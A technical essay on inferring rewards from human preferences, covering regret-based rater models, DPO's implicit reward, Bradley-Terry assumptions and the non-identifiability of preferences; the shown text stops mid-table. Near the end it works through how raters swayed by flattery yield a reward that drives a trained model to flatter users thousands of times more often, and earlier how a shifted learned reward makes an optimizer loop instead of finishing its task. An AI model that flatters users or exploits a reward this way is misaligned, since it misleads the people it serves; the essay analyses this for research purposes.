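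$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $V^*(s')$ is the highest total reward a person can expect from that state onward. Planning means finding that second term. If everything ends after one action, the term is zero and $Q^* = r$. An IRL program run on such a problem still contains a planner, but the planner only has to pick the option with the highest reward.

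The reply is correct, but it justifies the name "IRL" only for a problem that lacks what made IRL hard. With only one step, IRL and the wine regression are the same thing. The reply does show that the objection is about how many steps the problem has, not the logic of inferring wants from choices. Researchers partly choose the number of steps, and RLHF did not begin with one-step problems.

### Short clips bring the planner back

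Christiano and colleagues showed raters video clips that usually started from different situations and ended after a second or two, while the robot was still moving. The researchers assumed that a rater's preference depends on the reward summed over each clip, and they acknowledged that the different starting points make people's choices harder to interpret.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this the partial-return model and think it describes people's preferences wrongly. One of their examples has two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the second, the car escapes a crash with a scrape and loses some reward. The partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, but most would presumably prefer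 the second.

Their alternative is the regret model, in which people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\xi$ is

$$\text{regret}(\xi) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

The bracket contains what the clip earned plus the best that anyone could still earn afterwards. Subtracting it from the best total available at the start gives the amount that the clip threw away. The probability of preferring one clip to another is again logistic, but in the difference between regrets:

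$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\xi_2) - \text{regret}(\xi_1)\big)$$

A gridworld, a simple map of square cells, shows how much the two models can differ. The traveler receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, so the value of a cell is minus its distance from the goal. Suppose both clips start five steps from the goal and last two steps, one heading towards the goal and the other away from it.

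| Clip | Sum of rewards | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −5 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The sums are equal, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip 50% of the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose the first with probability $\sigma(4) = 1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98%.

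The regret model also needs a planner. $V^*$ depends on the reward, so each time the program updates its reward estimate, it has to recompute how much reward the best behavior would collect. This nested loop is why classic IRL takes so much computation. Knox and colleagues approximated $V^*$ instead. They prepared a set of policies in advance and recorded how much of each reward feature every policy would accumulate from each state. The program could then estimate $V^*$ for any new reward by looking up which policy in the set did best.

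The two models agree in one special case, when actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same state and run until the task is over. Then $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ cancels and $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$ is zero, so only the sums of rewards remain. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, provided that the conversation ends there. With data of this kind, reward modeling can leave out a planner even if raters think ahead, because their thinking ahead doesn't change the prediction.

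### How people judged a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants watched clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each ordinary road cell cost $1 and each brick one cost $2. Some cells held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. Participants learned these amounts and practiced driving the van, then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

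They scored each model by its average cross-entropy loss on preferences not used to fit it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the option people chose, so lower is better.

| Model | Loss | Equivalent probability per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss back into a typical (geometric mean) probability. The regret model did better, though neither model predicted individual choices well. A separate test supports the idea behind regret. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favor the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

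The practical test of a learned reward is whether it produces good driving. When the researchers split the preferences into sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With sets of about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return model's performance. Without that batch, the partial-return model produced driving worse than random.

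These participants knew the reward and had practiced the task. People who compare a chatbot's answers usually have neither advantage, so the experiment is stronger evidence that people consider what would happen after a clip ends than that they judge it accurately.

The regret model also has a theoretical argument in its favor. If people judge clips by summed reward, comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the reward's zero point, which can change which policy is best in a task that can end early. For example, if each step in the gridworld earned 1 instead of costing 1, the best policy would be never to reach the goal. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited preferences from the regret model always identify a reward with the right optimal policies, and that preferences from the partial-return model may not.

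### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Most RLHF work kept the partial-return model anyway, and it worked well. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) ask what a program learns if people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward.

The answer comes from rewriting regret with the optimal advantage function,

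$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for anything worse. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages. So under both models the preference is a logistic function of the difference between two sums, and a program that fits the formula can't tell which quantity it is adding up. If the raters judge by regret, the program learns the advantage function and its developers call it a reward. In the gridworld, the true reward is −1 for every step. The program would instead learn 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away.

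If the advantage function is learned perfectly, mistaking it for a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. It also makes them easier to find, because the highest-scoring action in each state is already the right one and no lookahead is needed. In simulations, an RL algorithm learned faster from the mistaken reward than from the true one. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why the partial-return model works so well in practice even though it describes people's preferences poorly.

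The trouble arises because comparisons do not determine the constant added to every score. Suppose the learned scores are all too high by $c$, so that a step towards the goal scores $c$ and a step away scores $c - 2$. Going back and forth once earns $2c - 2$. If $c$ is greater than 1, an optimizer will keep doing this and never reach the goal. If every loop loses reward, it will end the task as soon as it sensibly can, even in tasks where it ought to keep going. The researchers compared two uses of the learned function across 1,080 runs: picking the highest-scoring action directly, and treating the scores as rewards to plan with. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the total reward from the best available loop correctly predicted which would do better. Adding zero-reward examples of what happens after a task ends reduced the problem but did not remove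 it.

For language models, this changes what a reward model's score means. A chatbot's reply seldom ends the conversation. Suppose a user asks for help booking a restaurant and the chatbot asks how many people are coming. That reply accomplishes nothing yet, but a rater may well prefer it to a guess because of where the conversation will go next. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT nevertheless trained each reply as a one-step problem, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. The code is the same whether the scores are rewards or advantages, but Knox and colleagues call this decision unexplained if they are rewards, since rewards should add up over a conversation. If the scores are advantages, the decision makes sense because they already account for what happens later.

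On the second reading, the planner objection is right about RLHF. The rater did the planning, and the reward model learned the resulting advantages. Working back from those advantages to the underlying reward would be a real inversion, but RLHF doesn't attempt it. The learned advantages can therefore mislead when the environment changes. If a road on the grid closes, a planner using the true reward of −1 per step still finds the best detour, whereas the old advantages keep favoring the closed road. Knox and colleagues accordingly list changing dynamics among the reasons to learn an actual reward, but that would require tracking the optimal advantage function as the reward changes throughout training. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) mentions contrastive preference learning, which avoids that difficulty by learning a policy directly from preferences.

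### Deriving direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also learns a policy directly from comparisons, but its derivation starts from the usual RLHF objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this objective has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the optimal policy.

Take a single prompt $x$. The objective is to choose the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ that maximize

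$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Adding a multiplier $\mu$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1 and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \lambda + \mu = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

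The ideal language model is therefore a Boltzmann chooser with rationality parameter $1/\lambda$, weighted by the starting probabilities. $Z(x)$ is the partition function, which is as hard to calculate for text as it was in IRL, but solving for the reward puts it in a convenient place:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two rewards counts, so the term cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives a loss that depends on nothing except the probabilities of the two answers:

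$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x_i)}\right)$$

The direct preference optimization loss is the reward model's loss with a different expression for the reward. Developers can minimize it with ordinary supervised training, without a separate reward network or an RL stage.

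The expression $\lambda \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. Papers on DPO write the penalty strength $\lambda$ as $\beta$, but their $\beta$ is not the rater's rationality parameter. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and $\lambda = 1$.

| Answer | Probability before training | Probability after training | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.693 |
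| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 0.511 |

The implicit reward measures how far training has moved a response's probability, so A's reward is higher than B's even though the model still produces B more often. The rewards differ by 1.386, which implies a $\sigma(1.386)$, or 80%, chance that a rater prefers A to B. With a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the same change in probabilities would imply only a 53% chance.

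Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of this form, which differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as RLHF or better. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF with PPO, the standard RL algorithm.

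The equivalence may not hold when data are limited. Suppose that in the example raters compared A with B many times but never saw C. Final probabilities of 0.24, 0.36 and 0.40 would fit their judgments as well as those in the table, because the implied chance of preferring A to B is still 80%. But C's implied reward would now be much further below A's. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (ICML 2025) identifies this as a general weakness. The DPO loss may have several minimizers, and only one of them has the required linear relation to the true reward.

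### DPO one token at a time

The derivation treats a whole answer as one action, so it contains no planner. But a language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects which continuations are possible. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) redo the derivation with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

Now $Q^*$ is no longer the same as the reward, because it includes everything that might follow. With the penalty, the best policy and the value of an action are related by

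$$\lambda\log\pi^*(a \mid s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + V^*(s').$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

The left side is the implicit reward of a single token. The right side is the advantage, or negative regret, of a single step, with values that now include the penalty. Summing the right side over an answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus $V^*$ at the prompt. That value is the same for both answers, so it cancels when they are compared, which gives the DPO loss again.

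Rafailov and colleagues therefore describe DPO as a form of inverse Q-learning. The equations include the planner's output, $V^*$, but nobody has to compute it, because the language model's probabilities already contain it. This works because adding a given token to a given text always has the same result, and the researchers prove that each token-level reward then corresponds to exactly one optimal $Q$-function.

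"From r to Q*" also gives some evidence that the token-level reward is meaningful. It takes a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changes the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model changed at the altered words and little elsewhere. This is one of a few hand-picked examples, so it shows only that this can happen. A test of text generation is more informative. Searching for answers with a high probability under the DPO model should be equivalent to searching for a high reward, and keeping five candidate continuations instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. Keeping more made the answers very long and lowered the win rate, as usually happens when an imperfect reward is optimized too hard.

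However, comparisons of complete answers can't show how the reward is divided among the tokens, because two token-level rewards with the same total for every answer predict the same preferences. DPO picks the version in which each token's score is an advantage, so it has the same limitation as the reward model in the gridworld. It recovers how good each step was given what could follow, but not the reward that made it good.

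### Does DPO finish the inversion or skip it?

DPO fits Ng and Russell's definition of IRL surprisingly well, because the formula $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ recovers the reward directly from an optimal policy. DPO also qualifies if IRL must invert a planner, because it has one and inverts it exactly.

But the planner that DPO inverts belongs to the language model. In IRL, a researcher infers what a person wants from what that person did. DPO's equation instead gives the reward for which the language model's behavior would be optimal. DPO uses human data only in the form of comparisons, which it models with the same logistic formula as any reward model. It therefore does not supply the inversion of human planning that critics found missing.

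This inversion also works for any language model because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, every language model is optimal for some token-level reward. Even a model trained only on recipes, without any rater's preferences, has such a reward. Ng and Russell's degeneracy was the same sort of problem, since some reward will always fit. An implicit reward is therefore evidence about people only to the extent that their comparisons shaped it.

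The opposite view, that DPO abolishes reward inference because developers who use it never build or look at a reward, goes too far. DPO uses the same likelihood as reward modeling, and anyone can recover the implicit reward from two sets of probabilities and use it to rank answers. But developers lose a reward that is separate from the policy. A standalone reward model can score a policy's answers to new prompts, and the policy can then be trained to raise those scores, as in the last step of RLHF. Training on an implicit reward in this way would not change the model that defines it, because that model is by construction already the best possible policy for that reward under the same penalty.

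DPO has no separate reward model, but it infers a reward in the same sense as RLHF does, so it gives the absorption claim some support. The extra inversion in its algebra doesn't strengthen that support, because it adds no information about the rater.

### Implicit and explicit rewards in practice

The two kinds of reward are not interchangeable in practice, so the choice between them is more than a matter of convenience. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds, trained from the same six language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. The explicit version computed its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while the implicit version used the log-probability ratio. The paper reports how often each ranked new pairs correctly after training on general chat data.

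| Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Their explanation is that the implicit reward depends more on exact wording than an explicit reward does. The probabilities of possible next tokens must sum to 1, so making "yes" more probable can make "sure" less probable even though they mean the same thing. The internal representations of the two words are similar, so an explicit reward that goes up for one tends to go up for the other.

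The effect was most extreme in a smaller experiment, in which Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, so training had pushed it the wrong way. If rewording an answer reverses its score, the score is hard to accept as a description of what the rater wanted.

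The results for mathematics and code show that explicit rewards aren't always better, and the largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters. *RMGAP* (2026), a more recent benchmark of how well reward models generalize across diverse preferences, gives results consistent with those for chat. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama model averaged 55.4, compared with 70.0 for a strong explicit reward model of similar size. These models did not share training data, so the gap reflects more than the type of reward.

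*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that passing the comparisons through a separate reward model can only lose information, so it is puzzling that a reward model helps at all. The paper finds most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. A reward model can learn to judge answers from the comparisons, and RL then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model.

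Razin and colleagues dispute that this explains the difference in ranking accuracy. They trained both kinds of reward to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit reward recognized them with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit one, even though the language model behind it produced no correct routes. They accept that the explanation may still hold for the quality of the language models that RLHF and DPO produce.

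In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that either RLHF or DPO can perform better with unlimited data, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent the truth. They also construct a case with limited data where the true reward depends on only a few features, and RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to learn a useful reward. So a separate reward model can be worth training even though the algebra makes it look redundant.

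## Whether Bradley-Terry is a model of the rater or only a loss function

The case for absorption depends on interpreting the Bradley-Terry formula as a description of how people choose. Under that interpretation, a reward model's score estimates how much raters want an answer. But a developer can use the same formula without believing anything about people, because minimizing the loss produces a network that scores answers well. The score is then just a number that helps with training, and calling the procedure IRL wrongly implies that someone inferred what raters want.

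### What the formula implies about raters

Psychologists had the formula decades before RLHF. Under the Luce choice rule, from work by Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce in the 1950s, people pick each option with probability proportional to its utility. If the reward is the logarithm of the utility, this is the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, and with two options it is Bradley-Terry. An answer with three times the utility of its rival should be chosen three times in four. Christiano and colleagues presented their reward model as this rule applied to video clips, and they treated it as a claim about people. They noted, for instance, that adding up rewards without discounting models a rater who doesn't care when things happen in the clip, and that inferring the rater's own discounting would also have been reasonable.

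Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, work out what has to be true of a group of raters for the formula to hold. Every answer must have a fixed true utility $r$. Each rater undervalues each answer by some amount $b$, which can be negative, and then always picks whichever answer seems better. Finally, the difference between a rater's errors on two answers must follow the standard logistic distribution. Then

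$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = P(b_1 - b_2 < r_1 - r_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

In this account, each rater behaves deterministically, and the randomness comes from which rater gets the question. If the differences in error followed a normal distribution instead, the result would be the slightly different model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

The standard logistic distribution is centered on zero, which is a demanding assumption about rater error. Raters can misjudge answers badly as long as they err equally in both directions. If most of them overrate long or confident answers, the formula can only represent that bias as part of the reward.

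### One answer in ten at random

Christiano and colleagues did not use the plain formula. They assumed that a rater picks at random 10% of the time, so that with a reward gap of $\Delta$ the better clip wins with probability

$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.1 \times 0.5.$$

However large the gap, this probability never exceeds 95%.

| Reward gap | Plain Bradley-Terry | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
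| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% |

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" adds to Bradley-Terry a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, on the grounds that people make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the right answer is. Under the plain formula, the error rate falls toward zero as the reward gap grows. At a gap of 10, it is one mistake in about 22,000 judgments, which is implausibly low for contractors who spent three to five seconds on each.

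The error term also changes how much a mistaken label affects the reward model. If a rater hits the wrong key on a pair whose scores differ by 5, the loss under the plain formula has a slope of 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, so training pulls the two scores together hard. With the error term, the slope is 0.11, and the label has little effect. Christiano and colleagues list the term among several changes they found helpful in early experiments.

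The standard loss for language models leaves out the only part of the 2017 loss that accounted for rater errors not caused by difficulty telling two options apart. OpenAI's published loss for InstructGPT has no counterpart to it, and neither do the general accounts of reward modeling by Sun and colleagues and by Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. Some companies may use something similar in unpublished pipelines.

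### Ranking without a theory of the rater

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict raters' choices accurately. Its job is to identify the better answer, so it only has to put answers in the right order. They call this requirement *order consistency*. If $r$ is the true utility and $\hat r$ the learned score, then for any two distinct pairs of prompt and answer

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0.$$

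A score that meets this condition can differ from the true utility in any way that preserves the order of the answers. Bradley-Terry is one way to get such a score. Another is to train an ordinary classifier to predict, for each answer separately, whether it won its comparison, and to use the classifier's confidence as the reward.

To compare Bradley-Terry with classifiers, Sun and colleagues used three open language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without supervised fine-tuning, and two public datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They used an existing reward model in place of human raters and varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. To test each trained reward model, they used it to pick the highest-scoring of 500 answers the language model generated for a prompt, then scored that answer with the simulated rater. Across more than 12,000 runs, the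 classifiers generally did better, and their results declined less as the share of wrong labels rose. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

This result is surprising because the simulated raters made their mistakes according to the logistic formula. Bradley-Terry was therefore a true model of the rater in these experiments, yet a method that did not use it still usually performed better. That is good evidence for treating the formula as one loss among several.

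But picking the best of 500 answers uses only their order, whereas the RL stage of RLHF also uses the size of the gaps between their rewards. Take three answers that start out equally likely, with a penalty strength $\lambda$ of 1. If their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the ideal trained model gives the best answer 66.5% of the time. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 10, it does so 99.98% of the time, despite the same order. Sun and colleagues limit their claim that order is enough to methods such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. A developer who runs RL against the scores also relies on the gaps, and the usual justification for the gaps is that they reflect how reliably raters choose.

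If Bradley-Terry is only a loss function, there is also no reason to limit comparisons to answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues had the simulated rater compare answers to different prompts and got better reward models, especially when answers to the same prompt tended to be similar. This is a sensible way to gather data but an odd model of choice, because people don't ordinarily choose between a good answer to a tax question and a good answer to a request for a poem.

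Order consistency also requires assumptions about people. Sun and colleagues assume that each answer has one true utility, and that raters pick the better answer at least half the time, and more often as the gap in utility grows. They need this because a model that learns its order from the labels will learn the wrong one if most labels are wrong. Their guarantee that the model learns the right order is also weak in practice. For a model that matches 99% of the raters' labels, their formula guarantees the right order on at most 60% of pairs.

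### Reward modeling as density estimation

Dumoulin and colleagues offer another way to describe reward modeling without mentioning reward. Suppose each rater carries an *implicit preference distribution* $p^*$, which gives a probability to every possible answer, and prefers one answer to another in proportion to those probabilities. This is the Luce rule with $p^*$ as the utility. They prove that with enough data the best-fitting reward then satisfies

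$$e^{r(y)} \propto p^*(y),$$

so training a reward model amounts to estimating a probability distribution. A developer could fit the language model to that distribution directly and skip the RL.

This view resembles the loss reading in replacing wants with statistics, but it depends more on the rater's psychology. Its result holds only if raters follow the assumed rule, and Dumoulin and colleagues spend much of the paper on what happens when raters don't.

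Applied to text, the plain Luce rule predicts that raters tend to prefer short sentences to long ones, because every extra token multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated a rater whose implicit distribution came from a language model trained only on long sentences, and under the Luce rule this rater still preferred short sentences 97% of the time. When they adjusted the rule for length, the figure fell to 5%.

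Pooling raters causes a different failure. In a toy example, one simulated rater likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee, and nobody records who made which judgment. A model that assumes a single rater learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them wants. Similarly, when one simulated rater favored short sentences and the other favored long ones, the model trained on both wrote far more medium-length sentences than a model trained on either rater alone. A method for separating the raters without knowing who was who worked in the coffee example but failed with text.

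Here order consistency would not have helped, because the two raters have no shared true order to recover.

### Modeling ignorance and temptation

Some IRL researchers tried to describe human error in much more detail. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) starts from the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes they didn't. A model that treats mistakes as random noise will predict this person's behavior well but infer that they want to smoke.

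Their alternative includes false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an outcome $d$ days away is worth $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. With $k = 1$, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both sums are delayed by 30 days, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

In one of their gridworld examples, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. She would have gone to a nearer branch of the shop if she had simply wanted donuts, and she would have kept walking if she had simply wanted vegetarian food. Under a noisy-choice model, her walk can only be a mistake. The richer model allows a better explanation, that Alice prefers the café but did not foresee that the donuts would tempt her at close range.

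The program uses Bayesian inference to work out preferences, beliefs and discounting together. In another example, the observed person ends up at the donut shop twice and the café once, and the program gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café. A model that leaves out temptation infers that they prefer the donut shop.

A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it depends on what the researchers assumed beforehand. It rises if they assume that large random errors are less likely. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of walks like Alice's, and they rated temptation highest. That shows the program's assumptions are close to the ones people make about each other, but the data about the walker would have been the same if both sets of assumptions were wrong.

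### The easy version of the problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on comparisons, explained why he thought error models were the central difficulty. He supposes that a researcher has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers this problem wide open, even though the researcher already has all the data that could help.

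Christiano argues that predicting an expert accurately is enough if the aim of IRL is to do a task as well as the expert, but not if the aim is to do better, because acting on a perfect prediction reproduces the expert's mistakes. Doing better requires a model of which parts of the expert's behavior are mistakes, so he calls this error model "the main affair". The usual methods of machine learning can't supply one, because they judge a model by how well it predicts, and predictive accuracy doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

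He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational and a simple model of noise is roughly right. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company.

RLHF avoids part of this problem. A language model can outdo the people who wrote its demonstrations, because raters can recognize an answer that is better than one they could write. But the reward model still predicts what raters will prefer. For the language model to outdo their judgment too, a developer would need to know when the raters are wrong, which is Christiano's problem applied to judgments instead of demonstrations.

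### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalizes the same worry. It describes a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into behavior and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The pair fits the observed behavior $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

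Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behavior whatever the reward is. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Scientists often face this problem, since endless theories fit any set of facts, and they normally respond by preferring simple theories. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and by that measure three absurd accounts are about as simple as possible.

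| Account of the person | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing | Produces the observed behavior whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Wants exactly what they do | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action they take, 0 for the rest |
| Wants the opposite of what they do | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action they take, 0 for the rest |

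Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, so no program for it can be much shorter than a program for the behavior. Each account in the table consists of the behavior plus a few extra instructions, so its length is close to the minimum. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic accounts are longer, but they don't prove it.

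They do prove that the sign of the reward is ambiguous. Negating both the planner and the reward leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who pursues their goals fairly well from one who wants the reverse and fails in a systematic way. (The proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short to write.)

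The ambiguity that Ng and Russell found is milder than Armstrong and Mindermann's, because an observer can remove most of it by watching a rational person in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer can predict the person perfectly, so watching for longer adds nothing. The observer needs a *normative assumption*, a claim from outside the observations about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake.

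They see "no reason for despair", because people often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make, so people must share some such assumptions. Asking people to explain their own values is no shortcut, because their answers shift with details like the order of the questions.

In a restricted setting, a modest assumption can be enough to identify a person's preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers a person who makes yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and whose preferences are a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. Under certain conditions, an observer can identify that trade-off exactly, even if the person decides suboptimally. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann because the set-up assumes the form of the person's preferences in advance.

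### A flattering answer that wins 70% of the time

Raters' comparisons are behavior too, so the result applies to them. Suppose two answers have the same content, one of them also compliments the user, and raters pick the flattering one 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry gives it a reward advantage of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Now add a bias term $b$, which stands for a pull towards flattery that the raters would not endorse:

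$$P(\text{flattering} \succ \text{plain}) = \sigma(\Delta r + b)$$

The data fix only the sum $\Delta r + b$.

| Account of the raters | Reward gap | Bias | Predicted choice of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| They want flattery | 0.85 | 0 | 70% |
| They don't care, but flattery sways them | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| They want the plain answer, but flattery sways them strongly | −1 | 1.85 | 70% |

A million more comparisons would make the 70% estimate more precise without changing how plausible each of the three accounts is. The gap required by the first account also depends on the assumed rate of careless answers. It rises from 0.85 to 0.96 if raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues supposed.

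Training can turn this ambiguity into a large difference in behavior. If the two answers start equally likely and the reward gap is 0.85, the ideal trained model with a penalty strength of 0.1 gives the flattering answer about 4,800 times as often as the plain one. Under the second account, it should give the two answers equally often.

Assuming only order consistency doesn't help, because if the plain answer is really better, the raters are right only 30% of the time, and Sun and colleagues require at least 50%.

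A researcher could look for other evidence, for instance by asking the same raters to choose again a week later. If they then split evenly, most people would say that flattery had swayed them the first time. That conclusion follows only if the later choice is a better guide to what they want. This normative assumption seems a good one, but it has to come from the researcher.

### What a wrong model costs

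If we can't model human error perfectly, it matters how much an imperfect model hurts reward inference. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the inference against it. They altered the equation that a rational planner solves, one part at a time. This produced agents that were short-sighted, overestimated their control over chance events, were too optimistic, or cared only about the best moment of an experience. An observer then tried to infer each agent's reward.

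When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inferences were often very poor, and could be worse than if it had ignored the behavior. In one gridworld, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one. The observer often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength.

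An observer who knows exactly how a person is biased can learn more from that person than from a rational one. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging between other cars, with four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver valued speed.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
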